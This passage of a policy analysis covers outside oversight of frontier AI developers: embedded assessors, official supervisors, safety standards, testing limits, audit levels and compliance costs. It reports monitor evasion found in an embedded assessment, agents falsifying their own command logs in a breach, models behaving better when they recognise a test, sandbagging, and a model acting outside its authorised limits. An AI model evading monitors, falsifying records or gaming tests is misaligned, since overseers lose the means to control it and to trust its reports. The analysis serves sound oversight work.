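A developer can easily overestimate how well its own monitoring works, so some researchers want independent evaluators to test it from within the company. Charnock and colleagues call this an embedded assessment. The evaluators usually work in the developer's offices and have access to systems, staff and documents comparable to what employees doing similar work have.

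In the first such assessment, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of its monitoring. Changing a single setting made an agent's traffic look as though it came from another source, and the monitors then skipped it. A bug, which Anthropic fixed within a day, kept the monitors from covering the helper agents that an agent can start. Simple tricks got past the monitors even when they had been given a warning about the attack. METR described the problem with the setting as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems, so an outsider who could only send questions to the model would probably never have found it.

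The second assessment shows how much work an investigation can take. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI. They had planned two days on site but needed six. They examined about 1,300 session records and 1.2 million messages between the models, mostly using AI agents that were often unreliable. The work cost roughly $400,000. They could not question the model involved, and they estimated that the records were missing about 10 percent of the activity of the agents under investigation. In about 7 percent of the records, they found signs of a technique those agents had used to falsify the log of their own commands.

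Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors stay permanently and publish detailed reports at least every three months. The company could redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavorable. Assessors would take serious concerns to a named executive and then to the board. Eventually, they would also be able to go to a government body if the board did nothing. Until that last step exists, assessors cannot stop a company, even if their findings embarrass it.

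The largest developers have started moving toward continuous supervision voluntarily. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get employee-like access and publish its risk assessments. The company wants outsiders to understand its systems about as well as it does, because it cannot safely publish everything. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can make them redact some sensitive findings.

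OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. One of them, Apollo Research, will place six people inside the company for four months, according to its report *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training rewards models for undermining human control and whether monitors would detect models trying to do so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo Research may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell the public if OpenAI refuses, which is a useful protection but does not replace the missing evidence.

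A company that grants access voluntarily can also withhold it. In September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The same month, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained in a letter that Anthropic had not released logs the congressman had requested or told him how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorized limits. A voluntary system also penalizes openness, which is a good argument for making access compulsory. As Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, a company that lets assessors in risks bad publicity and lawsuits that a more secretive rival avoids.

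### Supervision by officials

Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, would give public servants the inside role. He defines supervision as the power to demand non-public information without first suspecting a violation, combined with discretion over how to respond. Supervisors can give informal advice, require a change, delay a product or begin formal enforcement.

His system would start by banning developers from training models with more than a set amount of computing power unless they submitted to supervision. At first, supervisors would mostly read reports, attend meetings, question staff and spread good safety practices from one company to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, order changes or, in an extreme case, revoke a license.

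Wills thinks supervision suits frontier AI because nobody can write adequate rules in advance. An auditor needs a standard to audit against, but a supervisor can ask why a test that used to take six weeks now takes two, even if no rule mentions it. Discretion also makes the system harder to game, because a company that knows exactly which documents an inspector will request can perfect those and neglect the rest.

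His longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, would allow supervision only where no other kind of regulation could achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the dangers of official discretion, and supervision could work. He believes frontier AI passes all three tests. The first is hard to establish, since Illinois's mandatory audits do not begin until 2028 and nobody knows yet how badly they will fall short.

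In the most intensive form of supervision, each company has a dedicated team of officials, which learns the company's systems and knows whom to ask. The team receives information continuously, through frequent reports, automatic data feeds and regular meetings, and occasionally examines particular subjects in more depth. It does not necessarily have to be based at the company. British bank supervisors mostly aren't, and an AI supervisor could read many records remotely, though examining a model's parameters is probably safer on site.

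Governments rarely supervise an industry this closely, because it is expensive. The expense makes sense only when a failure would do great damage and there are few companies to watch. Frontier AI clearly has few companies, but whether a failure would do great damage is the main issue in the dispute.

### Examiner teams for AI developers

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a standing oversight team for each covered developer, modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. Separate government specialists would test the models. Developers would report every quarter on how much of their AI research they had automated, and would report any major change within four business days.

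A companion story from ARI follows an imaginary developer, Unicorn AI, through its first year under these rules. A team of 10 to 12 examiners is stationed at the company. They can see test results, threshold assessments and records of who raised which concern with whom, but they do not approve research or sit in on product decisions. When Unicorn wants its staff to start using a new model, it gives 45 days' notice, and the specialists have 30 days to test the model.

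The specialists find that the model is better at hacking than the company's own tests had suggested. The lead examiner sends a findings letter, and Unicorn has seven days to respond with a plan. In the meantime, Unicorn cannot use the model internally, because its published safety framework forbids internal use above the threshold the specialists have identified. The dispute lasts a few weeks and never becomes public.

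In the story, the officials are competent, the company cooperates and the threshold is clear, so the story shows how the procedure is meant to work but is not evidence that it would work. The secrecy is also a weakness, because nobody outside would have known if the examiners had given in.

### Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners

The supervision of nuclear plants and banks is the closest existing model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and federal rules give them the same access as regular plant employees. The federal Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest bank holding companies.

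On-site inspectors can miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the lid of the reactor vessel, even though the plant had resident inspectors. The US Government Accountability Office later concluded that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission should have found the corrosion but did not.

Detection does not guarantee action either. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a day. The Federal Reserve, which had supervised the bank, published a review of its own performance that April. It blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that its supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and had not done enough to make it fix the problems they did find. The bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, about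 three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors had spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement action but had not issued it.

Silicon Valley Bank had tripled in size in two years but was not among the giant banks with the largest supervisory teams, so its case partly shows the danger of supervising a fast-growing company too lightly. A young AI developer could outgrow its supervision in the same way. But the slow response is also a warning about supervision in general, because officials who can choose when to act can keep waiting, especially if they want more evidence or fear a fight with the company. A deadline would help. If a company has not fixed a serious fault after, say, 60 days, the law could require the supervisor to issue an order or explain in writing why not.

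Frontier AI also has few agreed figures for examiners to check against. A nuclear inspector can compare the pressure in a pipe with a required figure, and a bank examiner can compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum. AI examiners would depend more on judgment, which makes their discretion both more useful and more dangerous.

### Monitoring the hardware

Officials could detect the training of a frontier model by looking for the large amount of equipment it requires. The state laws set their threshold at 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would take about 2.9 million days to do that much work, so a developer would need roughly 29,000 such chips to finish in 100 days. A project of that size is hard to hide from anyone who tracks chip sales and electricity use.

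In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated how ready the methods were in July 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development. They saw no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centers or monitoring them continuously. But chips that securely report their own location, or enforce rules on their own use, did not yet exist even as working prototypes. They rated software that monitors computing work equally unready, and warned that it may be easier to subvert.

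Hardware monitoring shows where computing happens and how much of it there is, but very little about what a model is doing. The Hugging Face breach would have looked like ordinary data center work from the outside. The method is therefore a poor way to catch a model misbehaving. It is most useful for checking whether a company has declared all its large training runs or is keeping a promise to pause one.

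### The costs of letting outsiders in

Privacy is the most immediate worry, because an AI agent's records may contain a customer's medical questions or a company's unreleased code. In the worked example, human reviewers would open about 1,000 harmless sessions a day. Officials with free access to such records could use them to investigate people who had nothing to do with AI safety. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by limiting examiners to records of tests and staff use, removing names from any customer records they do sample, and banning other uses of the data. The first limit would sacrifice relatively little, because the dangers that outside assessors have studied so far arose mostly inside the companies.

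Companies worry more about their secrets. Foreign spies or rivals might target the supervisors, as Wills acknowledges, and an examiner who later joins a competitor will still know what she learned. Charnock and colleagues answer that other industries manage these risks with supervised rooms, company-owned laptops, activity logs and limits on what inspectors may take away. Working on site can be safer than testing from outside, because the developer does not have to open sensitive systems to the internet. Evaluators who must wait before joining a rival may also pose less risk than the company's own engineers, who can often join one immediately, though all these precautions protect files better than they protect what people remember.

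Placing a team of 10 to 12 examiners at each of twelve developers would take 120 to 144 people, plus the specialists who test models. That total looks manageable, but it would be hard to find that many people who understand frontier models and will accept a government salary. Wills hopes that public service and real decision-making power will attract them. Until enough of them join, a few good teams at the most advanced developers would probably be more useful than a weak team at every company.

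The objection about arbitrary discretion is harder to answer, because supervision needs discretion to be flexible. A supervisor who can delay a product for reasons not written in any rule can also delay it as a political favor. ARI wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing frontier model releases on unspecified criteria. In September, Semafor reported that groups on the left and right were asking the administration to publish its AI security framework, which it had declined to do.

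ARI would limit this power by tying enforcement to criteria in the statute. An emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. But each limit removes some of the flexibility that Wills values. A sensible compromise is to give supervisors wide discretion over what they examine but much less over what they forbid.

### Alarms that arrive too late

A monitor that checks a session only after it has ended cannot prevent anything the model did in it. The malicious software that Claude Mythos 5 published was online for only about an hour, so a reviewer who read the alert the next morning could only have investigated what had already happened.

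Late alarms can still stop the next attempt, and they may help a victim discover what happened. A developer can also delay the most dangerous actions until a check is complete. An agent might read files and write code without delay, but have to wait before publishing software, using newly found passwords or contacting an outside computer. Most sessions would rarely trigger the delay.

A real-time monitor could miss a dangerous action, so the developer would also need barriers that work when the monitor fails, such as a test environment with no internet connection. Officials could not operate these controls for the company, because a letter of findings that allows seven days for a reply would come too late to stop an attack that takes an hour. They could test the controls by attempting a forbidden action themselves, without warning, to see whether the system stopped it.

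## Whether safety standards can be written and audits can show they are met

An inspector can easily check a rule that a test environment must have no internet connection by trying to connect. It is much harder to write a standard for whether a model is safe enough to release, and harder still to show that a model meets it. Aviation and nuclear power have standards like this, but their famous numerical targets play a smaller role than people often assume.

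### Safety targets in aviation and nuclear power

US rules require airliner manufacturers to make any catastrophic system failure "extremely improbable". Such a failure normally destroys the aircraft and kills several people. The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on how to comply, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), translates "extremely improbable" into a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. For failures that could kill or seriously injure a small number of people, the limit is about one in 10 million.

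Nobody could confirm such a figure by flying the aircraft. A fleet of 1,000 airliners that each flew 3,000 hours a year would take about 330 years to fly a billion hours. The manufacturer therefore has to argue that its design meets the target:

1. It lists what each system on the airplane does and works out what would happen if the system failed.
2. It classifies each failure by severity.
3. For the catastrophic ones, it traces the combinations of smaller faults that could cause them and calculates the probability from the known failure rates of the parts.
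4. It checks that those faults are really independent, since one fire or bird strike could cause several at once.
5. It shows that no single fault could cause a catastrophe.

For example, if two flight computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion, which meets the target. But if a fluid leak that could disable both happens once in 10 million hours, the true risk is about 100 times the target.

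The FAA treats a calculation that meets the probability target as some evidence of compliance, but not necessarily enough. It considers the probability of pilot error infeasible to calculate, so engineers and pilots judge whether a crew could reasonably cope. Emergency evacuation equipment is exempt from the probability targets because too many things can lead to an evacuation. For this equipment, the FAA requires particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations.

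Nuclear regulators work in a similar way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal of no more than a one in 10,000 chance per year that a given reactor's core will be damaged. At exactly that rate, 100 reactors would average one such accident per century. A companion goal, for a large early release of radioactive material, is one in 100,000 per year. According to EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute, recent studies suggest that plants meeting these goals would be well within the commission's underlying limits on harm to public health.

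To estimate the risk of core damage, analysts start with events that could set off an accident. In the NRC's example, a pipe carrying cooling water breaks, and analysts ask how often pipes of that size break. But when a plant owner wants to change the terms of its license, the NRC's *RG 1.174, Rev. 3* warns against justifying the change by risk calculations alone, because they may omit failures nobody has foreseen. The owner must also show that the plant keeps several layers of defense.

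Both industries can do these calculations because they have decades of records on how often pumps, valves, pipes and wiring fail. A frontier model's behavior comes from a vast number of parameters acting together, and no such records exist for individual parameters.

### The FRONTIER Act's test

Under the FRONTIER Act, the bill now before the U.S. House of Representatives, the test is whether a developer has reduced risk enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The bill sets no numerical target. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), licensed assessors would apply this test to the largest developers at least every six months. Other large developers would face only an annual audit of whether they had followed their own frameworks.

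The benefit test is reasonable as a statement of what society wants, but an assessor would struggle to apply it. Suppose a model's expected benefits are $50 billion, and it might cause a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion in damage. If the chance of catastrophe is one in 10,000, the expected loss is $1 billion and the model passes. If it is one in 100, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails. Because there is no record of such catastrophes to estimate from, two competent assessors could honestly choose either probability.

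They would also have to forecast the benefits. A model expected to bring $500 billion in benefits could pass with ten times the risk of one expected to bring $50 billion, so a company could satisfy a safety assessor by raising its sales forecast. In aviation, by contrast, an airliner must meet the same safety target as any other, regardless of how many passengers it carries or how much money it makes.

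Under a literal reading of the test, a company could also skip cheap precautions. A model with $50 billion in benefits and $20 billion in expected losses would pass even if a $10 million repair could halve those losses. A better test would also require any further precaution that was worth its cost.

The bill would leave much of the method to the assessors. License applicants would propose their own benchmarks and metrics and explain how these would keep up with the technology. A new under secretary of commerce would approve the plans and set minimum requirements, and could consult expert panels. The under secretary would have to revoke the license of an assessor whose methods had become obsolete, or who had verified models that turned out to fall short. In the second case, an assessor could keep its license by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction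 that the developer failed to make. This would protect honest assessors, but it would also give them a reason to recommend as many corrections as possible.

Nuclear regulation suggests a way to make the benefit test usable. The NRC uses core damage as a stand-in for harm to public health because engineers can analyze a reactor core more easily than they can predict deaths. The under secretary could similarly turn the test into narrower requirements that an auditor could check, such as how long a model's safeguards against biological misuse must withstand expert attackers. But someone would still have to show that meeting those requirements made a catastrophe unlikely, and there is little evidence that it would.

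### How many tests would be enough

Developers can test models far more often than manufacturers can crash airplanes, so it is natural to ask whether testing alone could establish a safe failure rate. Suppose a model has an unknown probability p of failing on each trial. If the trials are independent, the probability that it passes all n of them is:

(1 − p)^n

A statistician who wants 95 percent confidence looks for the value of p at which a perfect record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

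upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 trials with no failures, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials with no failures.

Three million trials are feasible for software. If each takes ten minutes, 1,000 copies of the model can finish them in about three weeks. At $1 a trial, they cost $3 million. But one failure in a million is a poor safety record for a product used on an enormous scale. If people run 100 million sessions a day, that rate means 100 failures every day.

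That might be acceptable for rude answers but not for catastrophes. To show that a catastrophic failure would occur less than once in 1,000 years of such use, testers would need about 110 trillion trials with no failures. At $1 each, these trials would cost roughly as much as the world's annual economic output.

Engineers met this problem long before modern AI. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a program that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

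They also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear and project the improvement forward. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98 percent per input after the first repair to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. They projected that the program would need 23 repairs to become reliable enough, and that finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

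One way to make software more reliable is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the answer that most versions give. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers make similar mistakes. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, 27 versions of a program failed together far more often than independence predicted. A company that puts a filter and a monitor around an AI model has the same problem. If each misses one attack in 1,000, the two together might miss only one in a million if their failures are independent, but they will still miss one in 1,000 if the same attacks get past both.

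People wanted to use computers in life-critical systems but could not prove by experiment that the software was reliable enough, which Butler and Finelli called "a terrible bind". Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that scientists can justify only "relatively modest" claims about reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recognizes how hard it is to demonstrate extreme reliability by testing.

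### Why real tests prove even less

The 3/n formula holds only if the trials resemble real use. Random trials do not resemble attacks, because attackers search for a wording that works and then share it. A flaw that appears once in ten million ordinary requests could therefore appear in every request from a determined criminal. The trials must also be independent, and a million slight variations on one question may reveal little more than the first thousand did.

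The formula fails more seriously if the model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Suppose it recognizes 99 percent of three million tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 30,000 tests then provide useful evidence, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. If the model recognizes every test, no number of passes can show how it behaves outside testing.

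In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues measured evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell when it is being tested. They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The human comparison group scored 0.92. Later that year OpenAI and Apollo Research found evidence that recognizing a test can change a model's behavior. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned being tested, and experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert behavior. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

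In February 2026, evaluation awareness kept Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, from reaching a conclusion about an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo saw no egregious misbehavior in preliminary tests, but the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

A model can also mistake a real system for a simulation, which may partly explain the 2026 hacking incidents. If testers make every exercise look artificial, a model could learn that apparent targets are harmless.

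Tests also become less informative as models improve. It is somewhat reassuring when a model fails a test of dangerous skills, but a model that passes may or may not be dangerous. By early 2026 Opus 4.6 could solve nearly all the tasks in Cybench, a public set of hacking problems, so a more capable model would get about the same score. Anthropic had a similar problem with biology in May 2025. It had not established that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards, but it could no longer rule that out, so it released the model with them.

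Tests of the same danger can give quite different results depending on the method. In a 2025 test of practical virology knowledge, OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8 percent of the questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties. This suggests that a model could help a novice a great deal. But a randomized trial by the research group Active Site, published in February 2026, found no such effect. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks similar to those needed to make a virus. Some used AI models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 percent of the internet group.

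Even this careful trial left a lot of uncertainty. AI multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by an estimated 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62. The trial also took months, so newer models were available by the time its results appeared.

Evaluators also sometimes disagree about what counts as a failure. Most large test programs use another AI model to grade the answers. Francisco Eiras and colleagues found in 2025 that changing only the style of an answer could raise the share of harmful answers that a grader missed by up to 24 percentage points. Human judges can be inconsistent too, and Anthropic reversed its reading of the hacking incidents within two months. An audit report that gives a single failure rate without naming the grader and the test conditions is therefore of little use.

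### Safety cases

Supporters of mandatory standards reply that developers could submit safety cases, so regulators would not need a single decisive test. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers already write safety cases for other dangerous systems, and airliner manufacturers make a similar argument about catastrophic failures.

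The simplest safety case for an AI model is that the model cannot do anything sufficiently dangerous. This is convincing for weak models, but it no longer works once tests cannot rule out a dangerous ability. The developer then has to argue from its safeguards. To show that a model will not help terrorists make a pathogen, for example, it might claim that:

- filters block nearly all harmful requests, based on months of attacks by paid experts;
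- monitoring catches people who keep trying, based on staged attempts that the monitoring team did not know about;
- thieves cannot steal the model and remove the filters, based on an outside security test;
- the company can repair a newly discovered weakness within hours, based on drills.

A safety case is easier to examine than a vague assurance because a critic can challenge each claim separately. The argument can also hold despite one weak test if the other evidence is good. But the developer cannot simply multiply the failure rates of its safeguards to estimate the chance that all of them fail, because someone who steals the model escapes both the filters and the monitoring.

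A safety case can also become a defense of a conclusion that everyone has already accepted. A British Nimrod surveillance aircraft had a recent safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry found that the document was full of errors and had missed the dangers that caused the fire, largely because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe. AI developers with a commercial deadline may be just as eager to believe that their system is safe. A regulator could reduce this risk by assigning a separate team to try to prove the safety case wrong.

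### Standards for process and security

Another reply is that a standard can govern how a company works, even where nobody can measure the safety of its product. The FAA already does this for aircraft systems too complex to test exhaustively. Manufacturers must define every requirement, check that the requirements are complete and verify that the design meets them. This process must be stricter when a fault could have worse consequences. In effect, aviation solved Butler and Finelli's problem by accepting evidence other than a measured failure rate.

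Process audits also stay useful for longer. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of a model's behavior, of the systems around it and of the company's decision-making. Gomez, Buick and colleagues expect findings about a model to become outdated fastest, because attackers find new tricks and developers released major models about every 110 days. Controls on access and record-keeping change more slowly, and the rules for who can approve or stop a release change slowest of all.

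Security standards are the easiest to justify because they don't depend on a theory of how models work internally. An auditor can check whether a test environment is isolated, whether an employee acting alone could copy a model's weights, and whether anyone reads the monitoring system's alerts. Such requirements would have addressed much of what went wrong in 2026.

But a company can follow every procedure and still build a dangerous model. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns plant owners not to rely too heavily on procedures to make up for weaker equipment. An AI company's promise that staff will review suspicious activity is likewise a poor substitute for a barrier that stops it.

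### Whether mandates produced the science

Some advocates go further and argue that regulators in other industries imposed duties before good measurements existed, and that the need to comply produced the science. If so, today's poor AI tests are a reason to start regulating.

Aviation's history partly supports this. The US government began certifying aircraft in 1927, decades before anyone proposed a limit of one in a billion. That limit came from British work on Concorde in the 1960s, which the FAA describes in a historical appendix. British officials estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. They concluded that such faults should cause a severe accident no more than once in ten million flight hours. Checking the combined risk of every possible failure was impractical, so they assumed an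 aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and allowed each a hundredth of the total, or once in a billion flight hours.

The FAA adopted this approach in 1982 and has kept the figures because aircraft designed under them have proved acceptably safe. A regulator's need to certify a new kind of aircraft therefore led to a new method. But officials based their starting point on the record of decades of flying, including many crashes. AI regulators could copy the method, but they have no comparable record to base it on.

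Nuclear power fits the advocates' claim better. The United States had been licensing commercial reactors for well over a decade when a government-sponsored study in 1975 made the first comprehensive estimate of their accident risks. Regulators funded much of the missing research themselves.

Both histories suggest that early AI rules should collect evidence. The state laws do this badly because their reporting duties are narrow. The aviation industry learned a great deal from near misses, and a duty to report AI near misses could let regulators gather evidence without waiting for a catastrophe.

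### Four levels of assurance

The auditor's access limits how useful even a well-written standard can be. An auditor who sees only what the company chooses to show can easily reach a true but misleading conclusion, for example by testing a public model with strong safeguards and never learning about a riskier one in internal use. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much an audit can establish.

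| Level | Access the auditor needs | Rough cost | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks or months of testing several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between written policy and actual practice |
| 2, moderate | Several months with partial access to the model's internals, samples of training logs, records of computing use, incident history and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in anything not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
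| 3, high | Several years with full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment |
| 4, very high | Permanent access for several independent teams, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that even well-funded experts have never considered |

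At level 1 the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. At level 2 she checks them, for example by repeating some of the company's tests and confirming that the model she examined is the one customers use. She also looks for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. Level 3 would let the auditor watch major decisions as the company makes them. Level 4 is meant for situations as demanding as an arms-control treaty, where each side expects the other to cheat.

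Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and want the leading developers to reach level 2 soon. In January 2026 they thought level 1 could be achieved immediately and expected level 2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if heavy investment began soon. They also want every audit to state the conditions under which its findings hold, so that a conclusion lapses automatically when the company changes something important.

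These levels measure how hard it would be for a company to mislead its auditor, not how safe its models are. A level 4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company ran every test it promised, even if the tests were poor. At level 3, Brundage and colleagues still allow for unknown weaknesses in the best available alignment methods, and auditors with full access would still miss weaknesses that nobody knows how to look for.

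The law does not yet use these levels. Illinois will give auditors unredacted documents, but mainly to check a company against its own framework. The FRONTIER Act would give the largest developers' assessors access to all the records, staff and systems they reasonably need, and would require disclosure of any important limits on that access. This looks closer to level 2 or 3, though how close would depend on the final rules and on who trains, licenses and pays the assessors.

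### Two conclusions from weak measurement

Opponents of mandatory controls conclude that the government should not require a level of safety that nobody can measure. If a law limited the chance of catastrophe to one in a million, no test could show whether a model complied, so officials could approve or reject almost anything. Companies would spend money on impressive documents, and the public might trust a certificate that meant very little.

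Supporters of strict controls draw the opposite conclusion, that a company should not release a model it cannot show to be safe. The company chose to build the model, profits from it and knows the most about it. If the company's tests cannot rule out a catastrophe, supporters argue, the public should not have to bear the risk while researchers develop better tests.

Applied strictly, the first principle would have stopped the government from certifying aircraft in 1927, when nobody could calculate the probability of a crash. The second would ground every modern airliner that depends on software to fly, because nobody can prove by testing that the software is reliable enough.

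When a new system has little data behind it, the FAA lets manufacturers build in extra safety margins and then relax some of the resulting restrictions, such as how often an airline must check a part, as evidence from real flights accumulates. An AI developer could similarly release a model to a small group of vetted users, watch what happens and widen access gradually. This would reveal common faults fairly quickly, but it could not rule out a catastrophe that happens once in a trillion sessions. It also would not work for a model that anyone can download on the first day.

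The opponents' principle is therefore a good reason not to write a numerical limit on catastrophic risk into law, since nobody could enforce it fairly. But auditors can already check whether developers isolate test environments, protect model weights and prove that monitors catch staged attacks, so the principle is a poor reason to reject rules on these. The supporters' principle is most persuasive when a developer's own tests can no longer rule out a particular danger. Anthropic was in that position with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and released the model with stronger safeguards instead of holding it back. Under a mandatory system, an outsider would have to judge whether those safeguards were enough.

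## What the controls would cost, and who would pay

Hiring an outsider to judge a developer's safeguards costs money, and waiting for the verdict can cost more. Mandatory controls have four kinds of cost:

- compliance work, meaning the staff time, tests and audit fees that a rule requires;
- delay, meaning what a company and its customers lose while a finished model waits;
- products that nobody builds because of the rule;
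- weaker competition, if small companies find the rule harder to bear than large ones do.

Most published estimates cover only the first, because an analyst can count hours of paperwork but cannot observe a product that never existed.

### Compliance work

Official estimates mostly cover the government's costs. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) reported that the state's Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year afterwards, largely on eight staff. Planning a public computing cluster, which the bill also called for, would cost another $2.5 million. These figures leave out what developers would spend, and they may be high because they came from the agencies that would receive the money. They are also based on an earlier version of the bill, which sent incident reports to the attorney general and required audits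 from 2030. The final law sends the reports to the Office of Emergency Services and requires no audits, but the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) repeated the old figures.

California's taxpayers pay for the state's oversight, while New York and Illinois charge large developers for theirs. A federal draft bill from June 2026 would give $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. The libertarian Cato Institute thinks this would comfortably cover the center's forecast costs. The FRONTIER Act has no official cost estimate yet. The Congressional Budget Office must produce one for nearly every bill that a full committee approves, according to *CBO's Recent Publications and Work in Progress as of December 31, 2025* (2026), and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the act as still in committee.

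The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives the most detailed estimate of developers' own costs, based on a strict draft of the EU's rules for general-purpose models. It assumes that each model would need five extra staff for at least three months, at San Francisco salaries, plus an outside evaluation, technical documents and a quality management system. It draws on interviews with AI companies and evaluators, and on compliance costs for cars and medical devices. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the estimated total is about €1.4 million, including €410,000 for the outside evaluation. This total is 0.07 percent of the nearly €2 billion needed to build the model. For a model trained with one hundredth of the computing power, compliance would cost about €820,000, or 1.34 percent of the cost of building it.

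The Future Society wanted stricter rules, and one of its choices makes the percentages look small. It counted the full purchase price of the chips as part of the investment in a single model, although a company can use the same chips to train several. If the chips were used to train five, the share for the largest model would rise from 0.07 to about 0.3 percent, which is still small. Estimates of the price of outside testing also seem fairly accurate. Brundage and colleagues estimated that their most basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and the investigation of the Hugging Face breach cost roughly $400,000.

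Skeptics of regulation expect more paperwork. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) examines a proposed Commerce Department rule that would have required AI developers to report to the department every quarter. The department expected the work to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each if there were 15. Three industry groups said this was far too low. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked three chatbots to estimate the first-year work for one company. The estimates were 280, 380 and 1,140 hours. He concluded that officials tend to underestimate these burdens, but one of the three estimates was below the official figure and another was close to it.

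He used the same method for an early version of New York's law, which still required audits. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), he reported chatbot estimates of 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours each year after that. Chatbot estimates are weak evidence, but even the highest figure, at an assumed $200 an hour, comes to $562,000, or about 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million.

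Official estimates can be much too low or much too high. Rinehart cites a 2018 Government Accountability Office review of 200 federal paperwork estimates. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

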